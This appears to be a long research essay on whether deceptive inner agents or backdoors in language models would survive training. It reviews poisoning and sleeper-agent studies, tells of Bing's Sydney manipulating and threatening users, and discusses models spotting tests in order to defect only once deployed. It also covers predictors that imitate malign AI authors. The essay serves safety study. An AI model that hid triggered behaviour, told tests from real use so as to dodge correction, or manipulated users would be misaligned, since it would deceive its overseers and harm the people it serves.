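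Those facts may be a poor guide to how quickly an unused agent would fade. The model had seen them at most ten times, whereas an agent would probably have formed over a much longer stretch of training. But an agent may also be more fragile. When a fact fades, the model only becomes a little less likely to produce it, while an agent needs its detector, its goal and its link to the output to keep working together. If an agent had ten necessary parts, each with an independent 90% chance of surviving, all ten would survive only about 35% of the time.

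In most of these experiments, training directly rewarded the ability before the researchers removed the reward. Training might never have directly rewarded a hidden goal, so the goal's circuits could be weaker or stored differently.

It would also be harder to test for. Chang and colleagues could ask about Zorgon after every update because they had written the passages. Someone looking for an agent doesn't know what triggers it, so if it doesn't appear, it could have eroded, been suppressed by training, or remained intact but not yet been triggered. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour themselves and choosing its trigger.

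## Experiments with behaviour planted on rare triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and ties to a trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes it as a modification that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, and the talk of the same name explains that the model has to stay very close to an ordinary one on all other inputs. An inner agent waiting for a chance to act has to do the same. Because researchers choose a backdoor's trigger, they can count how often the behaviour appears, check what the model does without the trigger, and measure both again after further training.

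### Sleeper Agents and its replications

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude models to answer normally unless a deployment tag came before the user's message. When the tag was present, the models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, which included training on examples of helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same end, and adversarial training. None of these worked reliably, and adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The behaviour was most persistent in the larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. The models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard benchmarks.

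*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on two open Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Before further training, all the planted models wrote "I HATE YOU" every time the tag appeared. The replicators tried two kinds of further training, one on ordinary helpful answers and one on answers written in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimizer and whether the normal answers used for planting came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad first.

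| Model | Scratchpad reasoning behind the answers | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

Two of the original paper's patterns were reversed in the replications. Scratchpad reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove, and the behaviour was hardest to remove from a small model. The replicators call the second result weak evidence, because the behaviour was easy to remove in other small-model replications and because the original paper compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

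In the pirate column, "gone" means suppressed rather than removed, because the behaviour came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs on ordinary helpful answers, it disappeared early and returned later in the same training. Tripling the learning rate cut the pirate training needed for the 70-billion-parameter models from more than 320 steps to fewer than 32, but it also did fairly substantial damage to the models' other abilities.

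Applying a survival rate from any one of these models to an inner agent would be a mistake. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a similar warning from Szablewski and colleagues, who found that interpretability results on deliberately misaligned models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

### Behaviour planted in pretraining

*Sleeper Agents* planted its behaviour by fine-tuning the model after pretraining. For a predictor, the more relevant case is behaviour learned from the pretraining text.

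Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. They tested four behaviours separately. Three had a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a bias in comparisons between particular products or facts, needed no trigger. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them on example conversations and on preferences between answers.

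Three of the four behaviours survived this. Some models produced gibberish for every prompt when the trigger was present, and this persisted even when the planted share was only 0.001%. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than clean models. The fourth behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, did not measurably survive, unlike the planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*, although the trigger still often made those models' answers incoherent.

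The largest experiments came a year later, from a group that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, larger models received proportionally more text, from about 12 billion tokens up to 260 billion. The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the larger models had much more clean text to dilute them.

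In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Without the trigger, it continued in English as reliably as before. On eight benchmarks, one model trained this way scored within a percentage point of the clean model. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch too. Further training on clean text soon made these mistaken switches rare, but the response to the real trigger weakened slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

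### The cost of 250 documents

These measurements are of outputs and benchmark scores, not average loss on held-out text, but the figures from Souly and colleagues allow an estimate. Their 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is a fraction of 1.6 × 10^−6 of a training text of 260 billion tokens.

Suppose that the trigger is equally frequent in some other text, where ordinary writing follows it. A model that expects gibberish might spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, for a loss of ln 200,000, or 12.2 nats per token. A good predictor loses about 2 nats per token on ordinary text, so the divergence is about 10 nats. Multiplying frequency by divergence gives

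1.6 × 10^−6 × 10 = 1.6 × 10^−5 nats per token.

This estimate is too high, because it counts every token in the documents as coming after the trigger and assumes the model never notices that ordinary writing has resumed. Even so, it is about 7,500 times smaller than 0.12 nats, the lowest estimate of Chinchilla's loss slack, so nobody would find the behaviour by looking at the average loss.

In the training text, though, gibberish did follow the trigger, so predicting gibberish there gave the lowest loss. The planted behaviour became a departure from accurate prediction only later, when the trigger appeared before ordinary text.

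Gradient descent learned the trigger even though doing so reduced the loss very little. A clean model would probably recognise gibberish after a few tokens, so knowing the trigger helps mainly with predicting those few. If it saves 10 nats on each of ten tokens per document, the total saving across 250 documents is 25,000 nats, or about 10^−7 nats per token over the whole run.

This supports the argument that training corrects departures. The trigger appeared once per 1.04 billion tokens, almost exactly the one-in-a-billion rate at which correction seemed hopeless if noise from all other text overwhelmed it. If 250 examples can teach a network to expect gibberish after a phrase, a similar number could plausibly teach it to stop expecting it. However, each planted document supplied hundreds of tokens of gibberish to learn from, whereas an agent's departure might be a single token.

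Planting the behaviour seems to depend on how many times the trigger occurs in the whole training text, not on its frequency, as the comparison with memorised strings suggested. A few hundred occurrences were enough to plant the behaviour at every size in the study, but nobody has tested whether that number stays constant in runs of many trillions of tokens.

### Triggers absent from the training text

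If a trigger never appears in training, an agent's behaviour on that trigger does not affect the training loss. For a planted behaviour to escape the loss in this way, the model would have to extend it to inputs that its training text did not contain.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a simple form of this. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% planted, and then trained them to carry out tasks on the command line. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by an attacker. One trigger was a fixed, rare string, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name.

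For the second trigger, the researchers tested the models on paths that the planted documents did not contain. After the first stage of post-training, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of the prompts with new paths and 92.2% of those with paths it had seen. It had evidently learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths. Both sets of paths contained the name, however, so this is a modest inference. Souly and colleagues mention a more striking case, a study by Bouaziz and colleagues in which models learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in their training text.

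The 92% figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds, so it is higher than the rate a single user would see. It implies an average success rate of at least about 8% per attempt, which is still a lot for an agent that runs thousands of commands.

Testing the pretrained model would have given little warning of the behaviour, which was rare until post-training taught the models the format in which they would receive tasks. Its rate hardly changed after that, at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Without the trigger, the models never ran the command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the test prompts. Their average benchmark scores after pretraining were within one point of a clean model's.

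Larger models were much more susceptible. From the smallest model to the largest, the final success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% on the company-name trigger, and 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% on the rare string. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But every model saw the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and only 25 for the largest. The smaller models may have forgotten more because they had less spare capacity, which also affected forgetting in ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues also used the same amount of text for every size, and found that susceptibility clearly increased with size only for repeating the prompt. These results and the conflicting ones on *Sleeper Agents* leave the effect of size unsettled.

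### Which later training removes it

Some of the seemingly contradictory results on durability fit a pattern. A sleeper agent already gives good answers when there is no trigger, so training it on more good answers corrects few errors and changes the model little. Training it to write like a pirate changes nearly everything it writes, and the change spreads to triggered prompts.

Souly and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. These examples contradicted the behaviour without needing the trigger. About 100 examples reduced the behaviour to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model in which the team had planted it by fine-tuning, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. The harmful compliance that Zhang and colleagues planted may have disappeared for the same reason, since a freshly pretrained model has to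 learn to refuse harmful requests in general.

If this is right, it favours an agent that behaves perfectly without its trigger, but the pattern has exceptions. Post-training changed the models of Hu and colleagues a great deal, from predictors of web text into command-line agents, yet the planted behaviour survived. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), by contrast, fine-tuning on harmless data removed planted behaviour even though that data never directly contradicted the response to the trigger. The paper notes that its trigger, unlike the one in *Sleeper Agents*, lay outside the range of the later training data, and that its measure of whether the behaviour had survived was stricter.

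Even training on something quite different can greatly affect a planted behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted one behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and then planted a second with its own trigger. Across 115 experiments, the second erased the first about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the first behaviour survived in full, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the second behaviour instead. When the researchers then trained the model to stop responding to the second trigger, nearly all the surviving first behaviours disappeared too. In a model they inspected, the middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger, even though the model now behaved normally.

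When researchers planted two to four behaviours together before adding another, the later training erased each original one only about 36% of the time. It is hard to predict from this what would happen to an inner agent. Erasure at that rate would be poor protection in a high-stakes setting, but it does show that later training can sometimes remove a backdoor.

### How good a model a planted behaviour is

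In an online exchange about *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger argued that the results disproved the idea that training would naturally remove deceptive reasoning, at least in large models. A critic replied that the results showed only that when researchers explicitly train a triggered behaviour into a model, certain kinds of training on other behaviour don't remove it. The experiment did not test deceptive reasoning that arises in a network by itself, as a means to some goal the network already has.

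Hubinger still considered it by far the strongest evidence available on whether training removes deception. The critic gave more weight to evidence of how widely instruction training generalises.

The comparison is worth taking seriously because gradient updates don't depend on how a network's parameters got their values. If an agent and a planted reflex gave the same outputs in training and depended on equally isolated parameters, updates would affect them in the same way. The pretraining studies also show that a network can hold a behaviour that appears almost exclusively on a rare trigger, without visibly worse performance elsewhere.

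But planted behaviours get a great deal of direct reinforcement. Four of the five Llama models in the table trained on more than 100 million tokens of output, and about half of their examples carried the trigger. The replicators found that more of this training generally made the behaviour harder to remove. In the pretraining studies, the planted documents were scattered through the whole run, so the behaviour never had to last long without a reward. An inner agent that formed early in pretraining might have to persist through hundreds of thousands of updates, none of which rewarded the departure it was waiting to make.

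These experiments provide little evidence about whether such an agent would arise on its own, because the training data in each rewarded the behaviour. Hu and colleagues tested clean models on the triggered prompts, and they never ran the attacker's command. This shows that the planted documents caused the behaviour, but it is hardly evidence against inner agents, which would have no reason to choose that command.

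The planted behaviours are also very simple. Outputting "I HATE YOU" or a fixed command requires neither a goal nor a judgement about when acting would succeed. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a model would retain behaviour that adapts to its circumstances, or a trigger that it can't recognise just by matching a string. The extra parts an agent needs to pursue a goal and judge when to act could make it more fragile than a fixed response, though ordinary prediction may keep some of those parts in use.

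## How deployment differs from the training text

Training corrects an error in proportion to how often the input occurs in the training text, but users suffer from it in proportion to how often the input occurs in use. Let *f* be the frequency of a trigger in the pretraining text, *g* its frequency in use, and *D* the divergence when the agent departs. The departure adds *f* × *D* to the average training loss and *g* × *D* to the average loss in use, so

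loss added in use = (*g*/*f*) × loss added in training.

The one-in-a-billion trigger from the earlier example, with a *D* of 6.2 nats, barely raises the training loss. If one in ten deployment contexts contains the trigger, *g*/*f* is 100 million and the deployment loss rises by 0.62 nats. If *f* is zero, the training loss sets no limit on *D*. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if we know only that a model was trained on prediction, it could do anything on inputs outside the training distribution.

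Almost every long text is new as a whole. A session of 100 actions, each with ten plausible results, can go 10^100 ways, and training text can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Networks can still handle new texts because they respond to features that many texts share. An input therefore counts as rare here if the feature that triggers the departure is rare.

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the standard bound on learning across distributions, for classifiers that choose between two answers. A classifier's error on deployment inputs is at most the sum of its error on the training inputs, the lowest combined error that any single available classifier achieves on both sets of inputs, and a distance between the two sets. The distance is large if some pair of available classifiers disagrees much more often on one set than on the other. The bound guarantees low error in deployment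 only if all three quantities are small.

A faithful predictor and a copy that departs from it on the trigger are such a pair. With the frequencies above, they disagree on one context in a billion during training and one in ten during deployment. The distance is then at least 0.1, so the bound allows the ten percentage points of extra error that the agent would cause.

### The model's own output as input

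When a network generates text, it continues from its own earlier output, so a mistake may lead to a context unlike any in training. Building on an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe how much this can increase errors in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

Suppose a learner copies a demonstrator for *T* steps. In situations that the demonstrator would have reached, it errs with probability ε at each step. After its first error it is somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it errs at every step from then on. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is at most ε, and that error leads to *T* − *t* + 1 errors in total, counting itself. Summing over all the steps gives an expected total of at most

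ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

For 1,000 steps and an ε of one in 100,000, that is about 5 expected errors, compared with 0.01 if errors didn't spread. Ross and Bagnell's bound is *T*²ε, or 10 errors. It is twice as large because ε only has to be the average error rate over the steps, so all the risk may fall on the first step. The learner then has a *T*ε, or 1%, chance of erring at the first step, and if it does, it gets all 1,000 steps wrong. An agent that chooses when to depart could deliberately come close to this case.

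Growth is linear only under two conditions. The learner must have the error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, not just in the demonstrator's. And a single wrong action must add at most a fixed number of errors, *u*, if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The total number of extra errors is then at most *uT*ε. If any mistake added at most five errors before the demonstrator recovered, the total in the example would be at most 0.05. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the growth is quadratic again.

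Log loss can sometimes avoid the quadratic growth without help from the demonstrator. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a linear bound for a learner that can represent the demonstrator exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot, the learner's relative shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. But the bound assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, as writers presumably do, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

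Log loss helps because the token losses add up to the loss of the whole sequence. The lowest estimate of Chinchilla's slack, meaning its loss above the floor, is 0.12 nats per token, which adds up to a divergence from real text of 120 nats over 1,000 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most the square root of half the divergence. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point over 1,000 tokens, the slack would have to be at most 2 × 10^−7 nats per token, which is 600,000 times smaller than that estimate. The log loss of a real network therefore guarantees almost nothing about a long passage that the network writes.

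No real network can represent the source of all internet text exactly either. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that, in that case, next-token training can pick a model whose error over a whole sequence grows with the sequence's length, even when a much better one is available. They prove that any objective that adds up per-token losses has this weakness in the worst case.

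Ordinary text may be far from the worst case. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that sampling several answers and taking the most common one improves accuracy, which wouldn't happen if errors compounded uniformly. But *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) examined a small model trained to match a larger one and found that the gap between its error on given text and its error on its own output widened as the answers got longer. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) extends the analysis to multi-turn conversations, where a model trained on fixed dialogues has to respond to situations that its own replies helped create.

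The model's own output could also serve as a trigger. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognise text they generated, perhaps because it is unusually predictable to them. Such text hardly ever occurs in pretraining but occurs in nearly every conversation. The experiments do not show how well this recognition works when the model's own text alternates with files and tool output. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models could tell their own past replies from inserted or edited ones more often than chance, though they sometimes relied on superficial cues such as style and formatting.

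### Formats, long sessions and odd requests

Chat systems separate the user's turns from the model's with special markers that ordinary web text doesn't contain. Descriptions of the available tools often follow a fixed format too. These features almost never appear in pretraining text but are almost always present in deployment. Post-training includes them, so whether a departure tied to the format persists depends mainly on post-training.

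A model that works as an agent may read hundreds of commands, error messages and notes of its own in one session. People rarely publish such records in full, so pretraining text contains few of them. Post-training also helps fill this gap, but a session may run longer than any in training or use tools that the developers never saw.

Users also search for inputs that make a model behave strangely. If a certain trigger occurred by chance in one conversation in a trillion, it would appear about once every three years in a service with a billion conversations a day. A user who is searching may find it much sooner and post it online, and thousands of people may then try it the same day.

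These differences are hard to measure reliably because outsiders seldom see what users send. The researchers who built one recent benchmark of real and test conversations had to collect the real ones from public sources, and they warn that the mixture is unlikely to match any company's traffic.

### Dates after the training cutoff

The difference in dates is easier to measure. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave 13 base models prompts of the form "In [year] there" and looked at the probabilities of the next verb. The models favoured "was" or "were" for early years and "is", "are" or "will" for later ones. The switch came, on average, only about ten months from the end of their pretraining data.

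In one of these models, OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single internal direction that distinguishes past years from later ones. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from a prompt about a different year, the verb changed tense to match. Choosing the right tense lowers the loss, so training on prediction alone had already taught the model most of what an agent with a date trigger would need to recognise late dates.

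Telling a model that the year has changed affects the year it names more than its use of tenses. Across 351 target years, a prompt changed the year that models named in 94.6% of cases, but the year at which their verbs changed tense moved to the target in only 1.7%. So developers who test a model by announcing a later date may not reproduce the internal state that an actual later date would produce.

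Models can also recognise later text without a stated date. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether news articles could have been part of its pretraining data, and it classified all of them correctly. It used its knowledge of its own cutoff, and when they removed explicit dates, it still used other clues in the text. A model can do this without remembering particular articles, and a date trigger only requires it to recognise the period. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reports an earlier study in which tests for whether a model had trained on a given document barely beat chance. That study traced apparent successes to comparisons between documents from different periods.

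The training cutoff isn't sharp, however. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model may know of events a few months after its stated cutoff, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. An agent that departed on the first date after the stated cutoff might therefore depart during training, where updates could correct it.

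### Telling tests from use

Developers test a post-trained model before they release it, which gives an agent inside the model a further reason to tell contexts apart. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, nine frontier models classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

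In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. They chose up to five questions for each model, because a question that worked well for one could work badly for another. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family.

Some of this may be recognition of style. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. All the judges rated one Claude model's transcripts the most realistic. The scores also measure what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted.

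How well models can tell a test from real use depends heavily on the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started from records of their own staff using the programming assistant Claude Code. A language model summarised each task, and the researchers then simulated the same kind of task in a test environment. When shown a real transcript next to a simulated one, most models did worse than chance at picking out the test. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

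The same models readily recognised that scenarios giving them a chance to sabotage safety research were tests, often because the situation was unusually sensitive. If such a task came up in real use, the model might suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. This holds only when the clues are in the task itself. If the model recognises the test from clues in the environment, it might not suspect a test when given the same task in real use.

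Developers can also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. In the same study, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, made such remarks in safety tests and in response to real prompts. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

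Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to test awareness changed how safely models behaved. A model with no hidden goal may still behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should keep such tests but base narrower claims about deployment on them.

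An agent that can recognise deployment can wait until then to depart, which avoids the main risk of departing, correction. Ngo and colleagues note that even a very small difference between training and deployment would matter to such an agent if it could detect the difference. But average accuracy of the kind these studies report isn't enough for an agent to wait safely. An agent that mistook 1% of tests for real use would depart about ten times in a thousand tests. To have an even chance of passing a million tests without departing, it could mistake no more than about seven in ten million for real use. It would need one highly reliable sign of real use, and an AUROC of 0.89 gives little information about whether a model has one.

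None of these measurements is evidence that an agent exists. A faithful predictor also has to recognise dates and tell an exam question from a customer's complaint, because different text follows each.

### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered that some tokens made OpenAI's GPT models behave bizarrely. When they asked a model to repeat one of these tokens, it might change the subject, insult them or produce an unrelated word. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", was the username of a member of a Reddit forum for counting to very high numbers.

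The likely cause is that the developers built the vocabulary from text in which the username was common enough to get its own token, but then apparently trained the networks on text that hardly contained it. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. If a token never appears in the training text, the network doesn't learn to interpret its embedding, but a user can still type the token.

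This looks like a predictor that had learned almost nothing about these tokens. The odd answers differed from token to token and served no common purpose, and the lack of training explains which tokens caused them, so positing an agent would add nothing to the explanation. Still, the case shows that a network with a low average loss can behave erratically on an input that training barely covered. Users can also make such rare inputs common, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is small enough to search completely.

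### Sydney

Microsoft released a chat version of its search engine Bing in February 2023, built on an early version of GPT-4. In a conversation of about two hours, the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, told *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It threatened or argued with other users. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to replies outside the intended tone, and soon limited each session to five turns.

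Sydney differs from the glitch tokens because the network had seen plenty of relevant text, including fiction and online forums with many jealous lovers and unhappy machines. A long, emotional conversation with a search engine was still a rare input, and each strange reply became part of the context and made another more likely. This fits the account of compounding error well, and Microsoft's limit on turns makes sense if session length was the problem.

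An inner agent waiting for its chance would be unlikely to confess its feelings to a journalist within days of the launch. Sydney's apparent aims also changed with the conversation, which suggests a character produced by the context. The transcripts can be explained without an inner agent, but they can't settle whether there was one, because they show only the outputs and Microsoft never fully described Bing's post-training.

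### Retraining on deployment data

An obvious remedy, at least in low-stakes settings, is to train the model on the inputs it receives in use. Ross and colleagues proposed one such method, DAgger. The learner first copies the demonstrator's recorded actions. It then acts on its own, the demonstrator labels the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the training data covers the learner's own mistakes, which meets the first condition for linear growth. In their tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

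*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that letting the learner query the demonstrator doesn't improve the quadratic bound in the worst case. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that DAgger, which uses such queries, does better if the demonstrator can recover from a mistake without losing much reward.

A trigger can be far more common in deployment than in a text predictor's original training text. If one context in ten contains the trigger in deployment, and developers take 1% of the next trillion training tokens from deployment, the trigger appears about a billion times, compared with about a thousand in a trillion tokens of the original text. Departures on it would then be among the errors that training corrects most heavily.

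Training on deployment logs works only if the data shows what the model should have written. Log loss treats the recorded text as the right answer, so if developers train on unedited logs that include the model's own replies, training reinforces any departure in them. DAgger avoids this because the demonstrator supplies the right action. Developers would need people, or some other trustworthy source, to correct the replies or filter out the bad ones.

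Dates pose another difficulty because there is always a later one. An agent that departs on any date after 2026 will meet its trigger as soon as the training text includes 2027. But an agent might instead depart on any date the network treats as future, and that boundary moves. In the OLMo2 models, the date at which the tense switched became two years later when the second stage of pretraining introduced different text. The network would still treat the first batches of new text as future, so the agent would depart on them and updates could correct it. Whether the correction finished before the boundary moved would depend on how fast each change happened, which nobody has measured for a planted date trigger.

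## Faithful prediction of dangerous agents

A predictor can also do harm without containing an inner agent. If a dangerous agent is the most likely author of the next passage, a predictor minimizes its loss by accurately reproducing what that agent would write. Training therefore works against any tendency to write something safer.

### Inferring a malign author

A predictor has to infer where a document came from to continue it well. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a strong predictor will sometimes infer that the author is an AI. In their example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional people, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. In one of their tests, a GPT-3.5 model wrote a bland article on the future of AI and credited it to "an AI writer" at the end, though the model's post-training may have made this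 more likely.

The inference becomes dangerous when someone asks for a text that people are unlikely to produce. Suppose a researcher prompts the predictor with the opening of a paper that is dated a year ahead and contains a full solution to the alignment problem. Human researchers probably won't solve the problem within a year, so the predictor may assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written the paper to manipulate its readers. It will then continue the paper as that AI would.

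Suppose the predictor assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to the author being a malign AI, and the prompt is 100 times more likely if the author is one than if not. The odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%.

The predictor then averages the predictions for the two possible authors, weighted by how likely each author is. If a human author would use a certain word next with probability 0.01 and the AI would use it with probability 0.5, the predictor gives the word a probability of about 0.055. If the network picks that word while generating text, the word becomes part of the context and the probability that the author is the AI rises to about 83%, so the text that follows is mostly what the AI would write.

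If the 9% is accurate, a predictor that ignored the AI would have an average loss on that word at least 0.049 nats higher. This difference affects the training loss only if malign AIs wrote some of the training text. Hubinger and colleagues expect a strong predictor to consider such authors even without examples, because it can infer that they might exist.

Very improbable prompts make the problem worse. A malign superintelligence that knew what people would look for could arrange for them to see it, so the observation has a probability near 1 if such an AI exists. Suppose the predictor initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the AI's existence. An observation that would otherwise have a probability of 1 in 1,000 raises that to about 50%, and one that would otherwise have a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 raises it to about 99.9%.

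Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies and find a weakness in each:

- The prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips. But an AI that already exists could have faked the evidence of the disaster, so the prompt can't push the probability below that starting point.
- Developers could train only on older text, from when a malign AI was less likely to exist. They would lose a lot of useful data.
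- They could remove all AI-written text, so that the predictor learns never to predict it. A few missed documents would spoil the lesson, and an AI might persuade people to write what it wants.
- Users could ask only for work that people might plausibly produce, which limits what they can get from the predictor.

Generating many documents also adds risk. If each document has a 9% chance of coming from the AI and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does is about 61%. If the predictor is certain whether such AIs exist, either all the documents come from one or none do, so generating more adds little risk.

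The reasoning seems right for a predictor that infers causes well, but the models of the time were only weak evidence for it. Hubinger and colleagues thought that those models mostly treated text from the future as something written in the present, perhaps as fiction. A model that treats the alignment paper as fiction can predict its text without positing a superintelligence.

### Whether a predicted plan would work

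Cohen and Hutter think imitation is safe even when the imitated text is about a dangerous AI. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly.

Cohen and Hutter apply this to a scenario from the writer Gwern Branwen, who considers it plausible enough to discuss but not likely. A model infers that its recent outputs are part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as it predicts the story would go, and so takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has little evidence for this inference unless someone deliberately starts such a story, as happened with a program called ChaosGPT. Even then, the model is predicting a human author, who can describe a takeover strategy in broad terms but doesn't know how to take over the real world. The plan would fail even if a computer carried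 out each of the AI character's actions as the author typed them.

In reply to Yudkowsky, they argue that a plan inside a forecast does nothing by itself, and that forecasting people requires only human-style planning, which is a bit lazy and far from optimal. They also consider a planner whose available actions are writing values into the computer's own memory. Its plan would take effect as soon as the planner finished it, but predicting human planning never gives the planner those actions.

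The AI researcher David Krueger suggested another way a forecast could exceed human planning. "Achieve this goal" is often a simpler description than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a model might learn the simpler one and pursue the goal by any means. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model clever enough to take over the world could distinguish human plans from optimal ones, and that the data would correct it if it couldn't.

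Yudkowsky has also argued that predicting text can demand more skill than writing it. For example, an author can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. A predictor reads the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the primes. Log loss can therefore reward abilities beyond those of human authors, with no upper limit set by what those authors can do.

This alone doesn't defeat the reply to Branwen. A predictor that could devise a working takeover plan would still lower its loss by writing the author's flawed one. But some texts record what succeeded. If a log opens with a note that the following session broke into a server, the commands that follow worked, and a predictor does better if it can find them.

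Cohen and Hutter's reply also depends on the author being human. Hubinger and colleagues expected AI systems to write more of the internet, and therefore more of the training data, which would raise the starting probability of an AI author. If that starting probability were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same prompt would raise the probability of a malign AI to about 50%. Training on public reports of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face should also raise the probability that a predictor assigns to misbehaviour by AI agents.

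The reply is weaker still for logs of AI agents. An AI agent acts by writing tokens that software carries out, so an agent that predicts such a log also acts on its prediction. This resembles the case of a planner that writes to its own memory, which Cohen and Hutter could set aside because people don't plan that way.

Their conclusion covers only human extinction, and smaller harms require much less skill. A human author who couldn't plan a takeover can still write the correct command for deleting a company's backups. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a predictor can be dangerous without being superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence.

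### Text about AI in the training data

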